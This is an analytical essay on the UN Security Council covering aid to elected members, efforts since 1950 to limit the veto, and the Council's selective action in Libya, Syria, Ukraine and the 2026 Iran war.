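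None of this early research measured how members voted. Dreher and colleagues did so in 2021 by matching the Council's voting records to aid and loans. Developing countries that voted with the United States on every draft in a year received about 42 per cent more American aid and 51 per cent more in loans from each of the two lenders than countries outside the Council. Members that disagreed even once received no significant increase. For World Bank loans, though, the difference between loyal and disloyal members was not statistically significant.

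The same analysis found that, in data from 1960 to 2015, membership by itself raised American aid by only about 18 per cent, which suggests that the original estimate was too high or that the practice had weakened. The voting results do not settle whether the United States pays countries to change their votes or rewards governments that would have agreed anyway. Dreher and colleagues controlled for how closely a country voted with the United States in the General Assembly, which makes general friendship a less likely explanation, but a government can move closer to Washington for reasons that those votes do not reflect.

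Most of this evidence concerns the United States, which has the largest aid budget and unusually good records. Research on whether China rewards elected members is inconclusive, according to *Strategies of a Rising Power* (2025).

### Does the money help?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, found that elected members grew more slowly despite the extra aid. They compared growth from the year of a country's election until two years after its term with growth over other four-year periods. Income per person grew by 5.2 per cent for elected members and 8.7 per cent for the rest. When they compared members only with countries of similar population, income and level of democracy, the gap fell to about 2.5 percentage points.

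*The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, a 2010 study by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, found the harm only in countries that were not democracies. Growth there was about five points lower, and democracy and press freedom declined. They argue that aid with few conditions lets an autocrat reward a small circle of supporters without raising taxes or improving the economy.

Their argument depends on treating election to the Council almost as a natural experiment, which assumes that members do not differ beforehand from other countries in ways that affect later growth. In *Misplaced Blame* (2013), Bashir and Lim questioned both this assumption and the role of aid. They looked at members whose aid had not risen during their term and found the same poor results, again worst in non-democracies. They suggested that a seat might make a government less afraid of international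 sanctions, or that countries already heading for trouble were more likely to be elected. One test in the original study hinted at the second explanation, finding that countries that had recently become less democratic were more likely to win a seat. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attributed that result to a few African cases and the region's practice of taking turns.

In their reply, *Aid*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) argued that loans could replace aid as a source of easy money, so a member without extra aid might still have been paid. The IMF evidence makes this plausible, but the argument also makes the theory harder to refute, since a government can receive favours in many forms. The link between a seat and worse outcomes is reasonably well established for non-democracies, but it is still unclear whether bought votes cause it.

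A seat may bring security as well as money. Smith and Vreeland (2023) argue in *UN Security Council membership* that elected members attract the protection of powerful states and are less likely to be attacked.

### A voice, or cheap consent

One can read all this as evidence that elected seats give outsiders a real voice. Elected members opened a route for aid into Syria and got a ceasefire resolution through the Council when the permanent members could not. Wealthy countries that receive no aid compete hard for seats, so money cannot be the only attraction, though they may want prestige rather than influence. Even the payments suggest that elected votes matter, since a government has little reason to buy votes that make no difference.

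The less flattering reading is that elected seats let the permanent members win consent while giving up little power. They gave up less than two per cent of formal voting power, and in return nearly every other state can hope for a turn. Individual votes are also cheap. At $45 million each, favours for seven developing countries in an important year would come to $315 million, while the Gulf War of 1991 cost about $61 billion. The earlier finding that states sitting on the Council criticise it less than others do fits both readings equally well. Members may be less critical because someone has paid them or because they now have a say.

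The Gaza votes count against a simple version of the purchase theory. All ten elected members, including US allies such as South Korea and Slovenia and aid recipients such as Sierra Leone, voted for each of the three drafts that the United States vetoed. Whatever favours these governments received or hoped for, none abstained. Money probably works best on questions that matter a great deal to the United States and little to the government being paid, and Gaza was not such a question for most of them.

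The two readings are compatible, because an elected member's vote is useful to a permanent member for the same reason that it gives the elected member influence. A permanent member that wants wide support for a decision, or to avoid a veto, needs other states to agree. It can offer them money or changes to the text. Changes to the text give outsiders some influence over what the Council does. Payments may secure as many votes, but they weaken the claim that the majority agreed with the decision, so both sides have good reason not to publicize them.

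## Attempts to limit the veto, 1950 to 2026

Critics of the veto have never come close to removing it from the UN Charter, so they have looked for limits that don't require an amendment. Since 1950, governments have taken blocked disputes to the General Assembly, invoked a neglected Charter rule on abstention, asked the permanent members for promises and arranged a public debate after each veto. A permanent member can still block any substantive decision of the Security Council, as Russia did on 30 October 2026.

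### Who has used it

Permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments between 1946 and the end of 2025, according to Security Council Report. They cast five more on three drafts in 2026, bringing the totals to 325 and 267. China and Russia blocked a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in April and one on monitoring sanctions against Iran in September, and Russia alone blocked one on Western Sahara in October.

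| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | 1990 to October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 114 | 44 | 158 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All five | 232 | 91 | 323 |

These figures come from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which covers vetoes up to 7 April, plus the vetoes of September and October. They total 323 rather than 325 because no official record shows who cast two vetoes on the choice of a Secretary-General, in private meetings in 1953 and 1996.

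Published totals also differ because some count votes and others count drafts. In April 2023, UN News' *Security Council veto should be ‘very last resort’* (2023) reported 58 vetoes since 2000, while another United Nations version of the same story reported 44. Both figures are right, because two permanent members often veto the same draft, which counts as two votes but one draft. Journalists sometimes also count a permanent member's vote against a draft that would have failed anyway. allAfrica's *U.S. and Russia Block Competing UN Resolutions On Western Sahara* (2026) describes Russia and the United States as vetoing each other's drafts. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) explains that the American vote was not a veto, because the Russian draft had only three votes in favour.

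A permanent member needs its veto only when it cannot find enough other votes to stop a draft. Until the mid-1960s Western governments usually had a majority at the UN, so the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did. Of the 114 Soviet vetoes, 51 blocked applications for UN membership. Decolonisation ended the Western majority. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since used the veto more than any other permanent member, most often to protect Israel. Britain and France joined the United States in vetoing ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. Britain and France last used their vetoes in December 1989, when all three countries blocked a draft condemning the American invasion of Panama.

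The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten. Vetoes then became more frequent again, with 36 in the twenty-five years to 2014 and 47 in the following ten. Since 2007, China has vetoed drafts only alongside Russia, though it has often abstained when Russia vetoed alone.

### Taking the dispute to the Assembly

The first attempt to get round the veto came from a permanent member, the United States. In 1950, while the Soviet Union was blocking further Council action on the Korean War, the United States and its allies used their comfortable majority in the General Assembly to pass the Uniting for Peace resolution. Under the resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly takes up the matter at once and may recommend collective measures, including armed force. Any nine Council members can refer a dispute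 to the Assembly, because a referral is procedural and no veto applies. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session. The Assembly's recommendations need the support of two thirds of the members voting.

The Council has referred disputes to the Assembly in this way eight times, and the Assembly has used the procedure on its own initiative five times. In 1956, Britain and France vetoed Council action on an attack on Egypt in which they were taking part. The Assembly then sent the UN's first armed peacekeeping force to Egypt, with Egypt's consent. The Council made no referrals between 1982 and February 2022, when it referred Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

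The Assembly can only recommend, so its resolutions work best when willing states can carry them out themselves. In November 2022 it proposed a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe set one up in The Hague. The Assembly has had much less effect on states that do not want to cooperate. In December 2024 it demanded the Gaza ceasefire that the United States had vetoed in the Council a few weeks earlier, but the war continued. The Assembly has recommended military action only once, in Korea in 1951, and lawyers still disagree about whether it was merely endorsing what the Council had already decided.

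Members no longer depend on the 1950 procedure. The Assembly now meets throughout the year and regularly makes recommendations on conflicts the Council is handling, although the Charter's text forbids such recommendations.

The United States has become less supportive of the idea. In November 2025 its representative told the Assembly that it opposed "any initiative aimed at circumventing the Charter's provisions" on the powers of the main UN bodies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* (2025). In 1950 the United States could expect to win most votes in the Assembly, but it no longer can.

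### The duty to abstain

The Charter limits the veto by requiring Council members to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes to which they are parties. Members obeyed this rule at first. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. The lawyer Enrico Milano found sixteen failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990. The best-known later case of compliance is from June 1960, when Argentina cited the rule and took no part in a vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

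Nobody is responsible for enforcing the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain, and it applies only once the Council formally finds that a dispute exists, which it hardly ever does. Members can also avoid the rule by arguing that a conflict is a "situation" rather than a dispute, or that a draft concerns enforcement. The other permanent members have little interest in objecting. When Russia vetoed a draft in March 2014 on the referendum it was planning in Crimea, no Council member said Russia should have abstained. Security Council Report suggests that the other four permanent members may have worried about losing their own votes in later disputes.

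In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which revived discussion of the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully. The draft had eleven votes in favour and would have passed if Russia had treated it as a matter of peaceful settlement and abstained. The 2024 Pact for the Future calls for full adherence to the rule. In November 2025 nine speakers, one of them representing a group of 27 states, asked the Council to apply it, but no Council member did. The lawyer Akira Kato argues that the duty still binds members because they never agreed to end it. That may be correct, but a permanent member faces no penalty for ignoring it.

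### Promises not to veto

Most later proposals have dealt with genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, where a veto is hardest to defend. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada asked the permanent members not to veto military intervention to protect civilians if a majority supported it, unless their "vital state interests" were involved. The 2005 World Summit accepted a responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, but its declaration left out even this limited restraint on the veto, reportedly because of pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

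Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland tried again in May 2012, presenting a draft General Assembly resolution that asked permanent members to explain each veto in writing and not to use it against action to prevent or end atrocities. Although the request would not have been binding, the permanent members opposed it strongly, and some other states feared that it would distract from enlarging the Council. The UN's chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, then advised that the draft needed the votes of two thirds of all UN members, citing what the Assembly had already decided about Council reform. The five sponsors withdrew the draft.

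Two voluntary texts followed in 2015, during the war in Syria. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states now support their declaration. A group of 27 small and medium-sized states, known as ACT (Accountability, Coherence and Transparency), wrote a code of conduct for all Council members, permanent and elected. Its supporters, 130 UN members and two observers (the Holy See and Palestine), promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution meant to prevent or end atrocities.

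France is the only permanent member to support both texts. Britain supports the ACT code but agreed to it only after the drafters added the word "credible", perhaps because it feared draft resolutions with a political purpose. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since 1990, support neither.

The promise in the ACT code not to vote against certain drafts also does little to constrain elected members. They can keep it by abstaining, which still denies a draft one of the nine votes it needs. Only permanent members give up real power by making the promise, because only their votes against a draft can veto it.

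The permanent members that refuse to sign also resist wording close to the promise. In September 2025 the Assembly called on states to refrain from "measures impeding action" against atrocities. Many delegations wanted the text to mention the veto, but some permanent members kept the word out. The same month, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, proposed that the Assembly ask the International Court of Justice whether permanent members may legitimately use the veto in cases of genocide and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about the answer, and the Court's opinion would not be binding.

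### A debate after every veto

The most recent limit, usually called the veto initiative, applies to vetoes on any subject. Liechtenstein and a few other states had discussed it before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus as resolution 76/262 on 26 April 2022. After a veto, the Assembly's president must hold a formal debate within ten working days, unless an emergency special session is already meeting on the same subject. The Assembly invites the Council to report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate. The state that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, but Security Council Report found that every such state had chosen to speak. The Assembly's president then sends the Council a summary of the debate.

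France, Britain and the United States were among the 83 states that sponsored the resolution, ten years after the permanent members had helped to block the 2012 draft. Security Council Report offers several plausible reasons. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and had already vetoed a draft about the invasion, so sponsoring the initiative was an indirect way to criticise Russia. Britain and France had not used the veto for more than thirty years. France joined shortly before the vote, under pressure because all the other EU members had signed. The United States could expect most of its vetoes to concern Israel, which the Assembly was already discussing in an emergency session.

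Security Council Report lists thirteen debates under the initiative through 2025, excluding emergency sessions. Three more followed in 2026. UN officials count differently, and Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, called April's debate the 21st. After the Hormuz veto, she urged members to "move from debate to action" and put forward draft resolutions (*PGA Remarks at the General Assembly on the use of the veto*, 2026). The next president, Khalilur Rahman, was more reserved when members debated the Iran veto in October. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying that the initiative "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council.

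The debates have produced more explanation than action. In March 2024, after the United States had vetoed a ceasefire in Gaza, the Council's elected members used a debate to make their first joint statement in the Assembly. The Council's annual report now has a chapter on the initiative, as Alajeeli (2026), a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, noted with approval. After a Russian veto in July 2022, the Council agreed to restore aid deliveries to Syria more than a week before the Assembly met, so the Assembly's debate cannot have contributed to that agreement. Denmark once suggested that the elected members' "collective voice of conscience" had helped to restore the deliveries.

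The General Assembly's debate on Western Sahara in November 2026 was typical. Russia defended its veto of an American draft that favoured autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty, and the United States defended the draft. Eleven governments had voted for the draft in the Council, but support for the American plan was weaker than that count suggests, because Latvia, one of the eleven, explained that its vote did not mean recognising Moroccan sovereignty. *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (García, 2026) reports that the Assembly adopted no new decision on the territory that day. The UN mission there had already lost its mandate on 31 October.

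### Have the debates failed?

India's ambassador, P. Harish, told the General Assembly on 26 October 2026 that the veto initiative was supposed to be a "harbinger of change", but that the large number of vetoes since then "tells a contrary story", IANS reports. India had a reason to make this criticism, because it supported Harish's further argument that managing the veto would not solve the Council's problems and that only wider reform, including new permanent members, would.

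Russia, which opposes any limit on the veto, had made a similar complaint a year earlier. Evstigneeva, in *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting*, counted 17 vetoes since the initiative began, compared with six in the "analogous period" before it. She said the 17 meetings that followed had no practical effect and had cost about $1 million in total. The two periods are not analogous, since the earlier one lasted less than two and a half years and the later one more than three and a half. Evstigneeva also said that the only two vetoes of 2025 were American, omitting the two that Russia had cast that February against amendments on Ukraine.

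Permanent members vetoed eight drafts and amendments in the three years and seven months before the initiative, and twenty in the same length of time after it. Nine of the twenty concerned the war in Gaza and three the war in Ukraine. The remaining eight are the same number as in the earlier period. The initiative did not stop the permanent members from using the veto over the wars that mattered most to them, but the increase probably has more to do with those wars than with the debates.

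The number of vetoes is also a poor measure of whether embarrassment works. If vetoes become more embarrassing, a permanent member may cast fewer, but its rivals have more reason to propose drafts that it will veto. Russia complained of this in 2022, telling the Assembly that vetoes often result from a "desire to portray the opponent in a negative light". Nobody has shown how often rivals do this.

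Supporters of the initiative mostly defend it on other grounds. Liechtenstein told the Assembly in November 2025 that the debates had shown that a veto is not the "end of the conversation". The debates let the 178 UN members that are not on the Council respond to a decision made in their name. Evstigneeva objects that delegates mostly repeat statements they have already published. That is often true of the state that cast the veto, which usually explains itself in the Council as well, but the replies from other states are new, and the meetings are cheap at roughly $60,000 each. India is right that the debates have not reduced the number of vetoes. They are still worth having as a public record of who supported what and why, though many of the initiative's supporters hoped for much more.

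### The hidden veto

A permanent member often does not need to cast its veto. If it lets the sponsors of a draft know that it will vote no, they may weaken the draft or drop it. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases in which open or implied threats prevented meaningful action. These threats are hard to count because sponsors usually publish a draft only when they expect it to pass. Security Council Report would like a university or think tank to collect evidence from diplomats, but warns that the diplomats may disagree about whether anyone made a threat.

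All fifteen Council members sit on the sanctions committees, which decide by consensus. When a state proposes a name for a sanctions list, the committee adds it unless a member objects or asks for more time. The committee meets in private, and a member that objects often gives no reason.

China has repeatedly used this procedure to protect members of militant groups based in Pakistan, its ally. India asked the committee in 2016 to list Masood Azhar, the founder of Jaish-e-Mohammed, and China held up the listing for three years. In March 2019 the United States circulated a draft Council resolution that would have sanctioned Azhar directly. To block it, China would have had to cast a public veto. On 1 May China withdrew its objection, and the committee listed Azhar.

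China may have had other reasons to give way, including its relations with India, but the timing suggests that the prospect of a public veto made a difference. The 2022 initiative, which India now calls a failure, was based on the same assumption. The episode also points to a weakness in the initiative. Only a veto cast in the Council leads to a debate in the Assembly, so a permanent member that wants to avoid a debate has another reason to object early and in private.

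Harish pointed out that elected members have a hidden veto too, since the Council also needs consensus for its presidential and press statements. But an elected member leaves after two years, while a permanent member can block a name indefinitely.

Counts of vetoes therefore understate the privilege. Britain and France have cast none since 1989, yet anyone drafting a resolution still has to find out what they will accept. The counts can also mislead because a draft vetoed by both Russia and China adds two to the total, although one veto would have defeated it, and because the Soviet Union vetoed some membership applications several times.

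### Which limits lasted

The duty to abstain is the only one of these limits in the Charter, and it has fared worst. It would take away a permanent member's vote when that member most wants to use it, and it relies on the Council's members to apply it to themselves. The voluntary codes also rely on goodwill, and they have attracted only the two permanent members that had already stopped using the veto. The debates have survived partly because they only require a permanent member to sit through some criticism and leave its veto in place.

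A permanent member cannot stop a dispute from going to the Assembly, because nine votes in the Council or a majority in the Assembly are enough to send it there. This is probably why the practice has outlasted the American majority that created it. But the Assembly can take over only some of the Council's work. In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have sent war crimes in Syria to the International Criminal Court. In December 2016 the Assembly created a body to collect evidence of those crimes for use in other courts. The Assembly could not give the International Criminal Court jurisdiction, because Syria had not accepted the court's authority and only the Security Council could override that.

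## When the Council acts and when it does not

In March 2011 the Security Council authorised military action in Libya about a month after the first protests there. It never did anything comparable in Syria, where a much deadlier war began the same spring. Critics call this selective action, meaning that the Council acts on some crises but not on others of similar gravity. The veto, which they usually blame, explains part of the difference, but the Council has also stayed out of crises in which no permanent member threatened a veto.

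### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi's government began shooting protesters in February 2011, and the protests turned into an armed revolt. On 26 February the Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and several relatives, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. When government forces advanced on Benghazi, the rebels' main city, the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council adopted resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. The Council had never before authorised force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government.

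American, British and French aircraft began bombing two days later, and NATO soon took command. The airstrikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days but continued for seven months. In April the leaders of the three countries wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. France dropped weapons to the rebels, who captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

Russia and China complained that NATO had used a mandate for protecting civilians to overthrow a government. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, made the same complaint. In 2016 the foreign affairs committee of Britain's House of Commons also concluded that the operation had drifted into regime change. NATO's defenders reply that civilians were not safe while Gaddafi's army could attack them, and that the Council had chosen very broad wording. Even the arms deliveries have a legal defence, because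 the resolution authorised protective measures "notwithstanding" the embargo.

Whichever reading is right, the states that had abstained could do little about it. The mandate had no end date, and narrowing it would have taken a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed. The Council voted to end the mandate a week after Gaddafi's death. Any permanent member can block an operation before the Council authorises it, but afterwards a permanent member that supports the operation can veto attempts to restrict it.

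### Syria after Libya

On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft condemning the Syrian government's repression, although its sponsors had removed the sanctions they first wanted. The Russian ambassador told the Council that it could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya. Brazil, India and South Africa, which had also objected to NATO's campaign there, abstained. The sponsors returned in February 2012 with a text that supported an Arab League plan for a political transition and stated that it did not authorise force. The new text won over India and South Africa and received thirteen votes, but Russia and China vetoed it too.

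Between 2011 and 2023 Russia vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria, and China joined it on ten of them, according to Security Council Report. NATO's air campaign in Libya plausibly explains the first few vetoes, but it is a poor explanation for most of the rest. Six of the drafts dealt with chemical weapons and five with aid deliveries, and allowing food convoys was unlikely to lead to a similar campaign. In September 2015 Russia sent its air force to fight for the Syrian government. It cast fourteen of the eighteen vetoes after that, when it was protecting its own military operation as well as an ally.

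Russia and China had opposed this kind of intervention before Libya, vetoing draft resolutions on repression in Myanmar in 2007 and on Zimbabwe in 2008. Russia had a naval base in Syria and sold weapons to its government, so it would probably have protected President Bashar al-Assad even without the Libyan campaign. But the campaign gave Russia an argument that other governments took seriously, at least until February 2012.

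Libya may have had a greater effect on what the Council authorised elsewhere. Over the next few years, the Council approved military operations in Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but always with the consent of the country's authorities. Russia and China could support these operations without setting another precedent for removing a government.

The Council could still act on Syria when the permanent members agreed. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia negotiated an agreement for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. In September, the Council voted unanimously to make the agreement binding. Inspectors removed and destroyed the stockpile Syria declared, but Syria had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued.

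### Panama and Ukraine

The United States invaded Panama on 20 December 1989 with more than 20,000 troops and overthrew its ruler, General Manuel Noriega. Three days later ten Council members voted for a draft resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded an American withdrawal. The United States, Britain and France vetoed it. The General Assembly then deplored the invasion by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions, and the operation continued. In January the United States also vetoed a draft about its soldiers' search of a Nicaraguan diplomat's residence in Panama.

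Iraq invaded Kuwait eight months after the United States invaded Panama. The Council condemned Iraq the same day, imposed a trade embargo within a week and authorised force in November. Iraq had annexed its neighbour and threatened the world's oil supply, while the United States had installed the apparent winner of a Panamanian election and soon withdrawn most of its invasion force. Those differences might explain why the Council treated Iraq more harshly, but not why it could not even criticise the United States when ten of its fifteen members wanted to.

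Russia's position over Ukraine has been similar. It vetoed the February 2022 draft on the invasion and another that September condemning its attempt to annex four Ukrainian regions. The Council did not call for an end to the war until 24 February 2025, when it adopted an American draft that mourned the dead on both sides and urged a lasting peace but did not identify Russia as the invader. Ten members voted for it, including Russia and the United States. Britain, France and the three other European members abstained after Russia vetoed two of their amendments.

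Russia can block Council decisions about the war in Ukraine but cannot keep the war off the agenda. Security Council Report's *Status Update since our June Forecast* (2026) lists four meetings in June 2026 on the war and its effects. Ukraine requested two of them, and Romania requested another after a drone carrying explosives crashed onto an apartment building there. Belarus, with Russian support, requested the fourth, about an alleged Ukrainian strike on a bus carrying Belarusian schoolchildren.

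### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Arab Gulf states, several of which host American forces. It also blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas before the war. The Council voted on four important drafts in the next seven months.

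| Date | Draft | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Condemn Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours | 13 | 0 | 2 | Adopted |
| 11 March | Urge all parties to stop fighting | 4 | 2 | 9 | Too few votes |
| 7 April | Encourage states to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by China and Russia |
| 17 September | Extend the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by China and Russia |

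In *Resolution 2817* (UN Security Council, 2026), which Bahrain proposed on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan, the Council condemned Iran's attacks on seven Arab countries, demanded that they stop, and affirmed the right of self-defence against them. The text never mentions the United States or Israel. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "blatant misuse" of the Council, according to Agence France-Presse's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). China and Russia also thought the text one-sided, but they abstained and let it pass.

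Russia then proposed its own draft, which urged "all parties" to stop fighting without naming any of them. It failed because only four members voted for it. Latvia agreed with its aims but voted against it, saying that Russia was violating the same principles every day (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). Global Issues later included resolutions to end the Iran war among those that permanent members had vetoed, but this draft failed without a veto. The nine members that abstained may have distrusted Russia, wished not to offend the United States, or expected the United States to veto the draft anyway.

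Bahrain's next draft was meant to reopen the strait. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) describes how the draft's wording changed over several rounds of negotiation. The first version authorised "all necessary means", the usual phrase for military action. Russia, China and France objected, so Bahrain limited it to defensive means. It then removed the authorisation and merely encouraged interested states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships. Russia and China vetoed this version, Pakistan and Colombia abstained, and the other eleven members voted in favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia and China veto UN Security Council resolution*.

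The Russian ambassador still called the text a "blank check" for further escalation, and the Chinese ambassador warned that its language could be abused (UNifeed, *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ RESOLUTION*, 2026). Their objection resembles the complaint about Libya. They also had a more immediate reason to worry, because President Trump had threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges if it did not open the strait that evening. But the draft authorised nothing, and a month earlier Russia and China had accepted a condemnation of Iran's actions in the strait. They were most likely unwilling to give even political support to a naval operation that the United States might join.

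Lederer and Amiri doubted that such a weak resolution would have changed the war. Iran had not obeyed the stronger demands of March. In late September, it was still offering to reopen the strait only if the United States met its conditions. France was then working with the United States on another draft, which would reaffirm freedom of navigation and support peaceful efforts to restore it, according to the Associated Press's *France working on UN resolution for Strait of Hormuz navigation* (2026).

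### Sanctions that return without a vote

The September veto arose from an older dispute about Iran's nuclear programme. In 2015 the Council endorsed an agreement that lifted UN sanctions in exchange for limits on the programme and set an unusual rule for restoring them. According to UN News (2025), any party could report a serious breach, and the Council then had to vote within thirty days on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. If the draft failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

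This rule, known as snapback, reversed the usual effect of the veto. Iran's supporters needed nine votes and no veto to keep the sanctions lifted, so any permanent member could restore them by voting no. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. The United Nations record shows that the draft to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favor, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, and nine against. The sanctions returned that September, and Russia and China could not veto them.

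Russia and China responded by denying that the sanctions were back in force and by obstructing the bodies that supervise them. A year later the sanctions committee had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). It also had no expert panel to investigate violations, because members appoint the experts by consensus. In June 2026 Russia tried to stop a Council briefing on the committee's work, but it could not veto a procedural question and lost the vote eleven to two. On 17 September Russia and China used their vetoes to end the panel's mandate, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

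Russia had done much the same in March 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. In both cases the sanctions remained legally in force. A rule like snapback can therefore stop a permanent member from blocking a decision, but the decision will have less effect if the staff and committees that enforce it still depend on that member's agreement.

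### Severity, interests and cost

These wars are the Council's best-known cases, and they may give a misleading impression of its ordinary work. In a 2012 study of international crises between 1945 and 2002, the political scientists Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt tested whether the depth of the UN's involvement was better explained by the mission set out in the Charter or by the interests of the five permanent members, such as their ties to the states in the crisis. They represented the Charter's mission with measures of a crisis's severity and its potential to escalate. These measures predicted the UN's involvement better than the interests of the five did.

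The finding counts against the view that the UN is merely a tool of the permanent members. But involvement includes steps much milder than sanctions or force, and a permanent member that would veto an embargo may accept an appeal for calm. A factor that blocks all action in a few cases can also look unimportant in an average over many.

Suppose there are 300 crises, and a permanent member is a party to 30 of them. Half the crises in each group are severe. The UN never acts against a permanent member, but in the other 270 crises it acts on 60 per cent of the severe ones and 20 per cent of the mild ones. Severity then accounts for more than twice as much of the variation in UN action as the involvement of a permanent member. A researcher could correctly report that severity was the better predictor, even though the permanent members had complete immunity.

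In a 2017 book, Martin Binder compared about thirty humanitarian crises after the Cold War to find which combinations of conditions led the UN to take strong measures such as sanctions or military force. Great human suffering was important but did not lead to strong action by itself. The UN also had to have already invested money and reputation in the crisis, and either the crisis had to be spilling over into neighbouring countries or the target had to be too weak to put up much resistance. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three could change the result, but Binder's explanation fits several crises that the veto does not explain.

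Rwanda is the most important example of the Council failing when no member used a veto. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide, the Council voted unanimously to cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 soldiers to 270. Hardly any government was willing to send troops, so the Council would probably have failed Rwanda even if the veto had not existed. Ten Belgian peacekeepers had just died in Rwanda, and eighteen American soldiers had died in Somalia the previous October. In May the Council approved a new force of 5,500, but governments took months to supply it.

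By Binder's conditions, the Council had strong reasons to act on Syria, because the spillover was severe. More than five million refugees fled to other countries, and Islamic State used Syrian territory to organise attacks in Europe. The Syrian army would have been a more difficult opponent than Libya's, which may have discouraged military intervention. The army's strength was no obstacle to an arms embargo or a referral to the International Criminal Court, but Russia's veto was an obstacle to both.

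The effect of a target's strength is harder to separate from that of the veto, because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons and few governments would attack them whatever the voting rule. North Korea has nuclear weapons but no veto, and between 2006 and 2017 the Council unanimously imposed increasingly severe sanctions on it. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council imposed no sanctions, although the United States, the European Union and others imposed their own. Nuclear weapons probably protect both countries from UN military action, but only Russia could veto UN sanctions.

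The veto also affects which crises reach a vote. Tens of thousands of people died in Russia's two wars in Chechnya between 1994 and 2009, but no Council member put a draft resolution about them to a vote. Members probably saw no point in proposing a draft that Russia would certainly veto, and few governments wanted a quarrel with Russia.

Cost and lack of interest probably explain most cases in which the Council does too little about a weak country that no permanent member cares about. The veto is the better explanation when many governments are already willing to act, as with Syria and Ukraine.

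### Does the veto prevent war between great powers?

Defenders of the veto can accept all this and still argue that it works as intended. In their view, a UN that tried to coerce a great power would risk a world war, which would kill far more people than the Council's failures have. Security Council Report describes the founders' idea that permanent members could restrain one another from overreaching and so avoid conflict among themselves. On this view, the deadlock over Ukraine is acceptable because it keeps the UN from having to fight Russia.

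The closest thing to a test is the Korean War, when the UN acted without the consent of Moscow or Beijing and ended up at war with a great power. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because Taipei still held China's seat, so it was not there to veto when the Council recommended military help for South Korea. An American-led force fought under the UN flag. China entered the war that autumn as the force approached the Chinese border, and its army fought UN troops for more than two and a half years.

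However, President Truman had ordered American air and naval forces into action before the Council made that recommendation. The United States would almost certainly have fought without it, and China would have had the same reason to intervene. A Soviet veto would have kept the UN's name and flag out of the war but probably would not have prevented it. The veto can stop the Council from starting or joining a war against a permanent member, but it can't stop permanent members from acting against each other on their own.

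Removing the veto would not automatically lead to such a war either. The draft resolution of February 2022 would have deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal, without ordering anyone to fight. Under the Charter, governments were supposed to put troops at the Council's disposal through special agreements, but none ever did, so the Council can only authorise volunteers. A war with Russia would need nine votes and a country willing to fight it. Sanctions are more realistic. They would have legally obliged every UN member to stop trading with Russia, and Russia might have left the organisation. That risk is a good argument that the veto keeps great powers in the UN, but it does not show that the veto keeps the peace.

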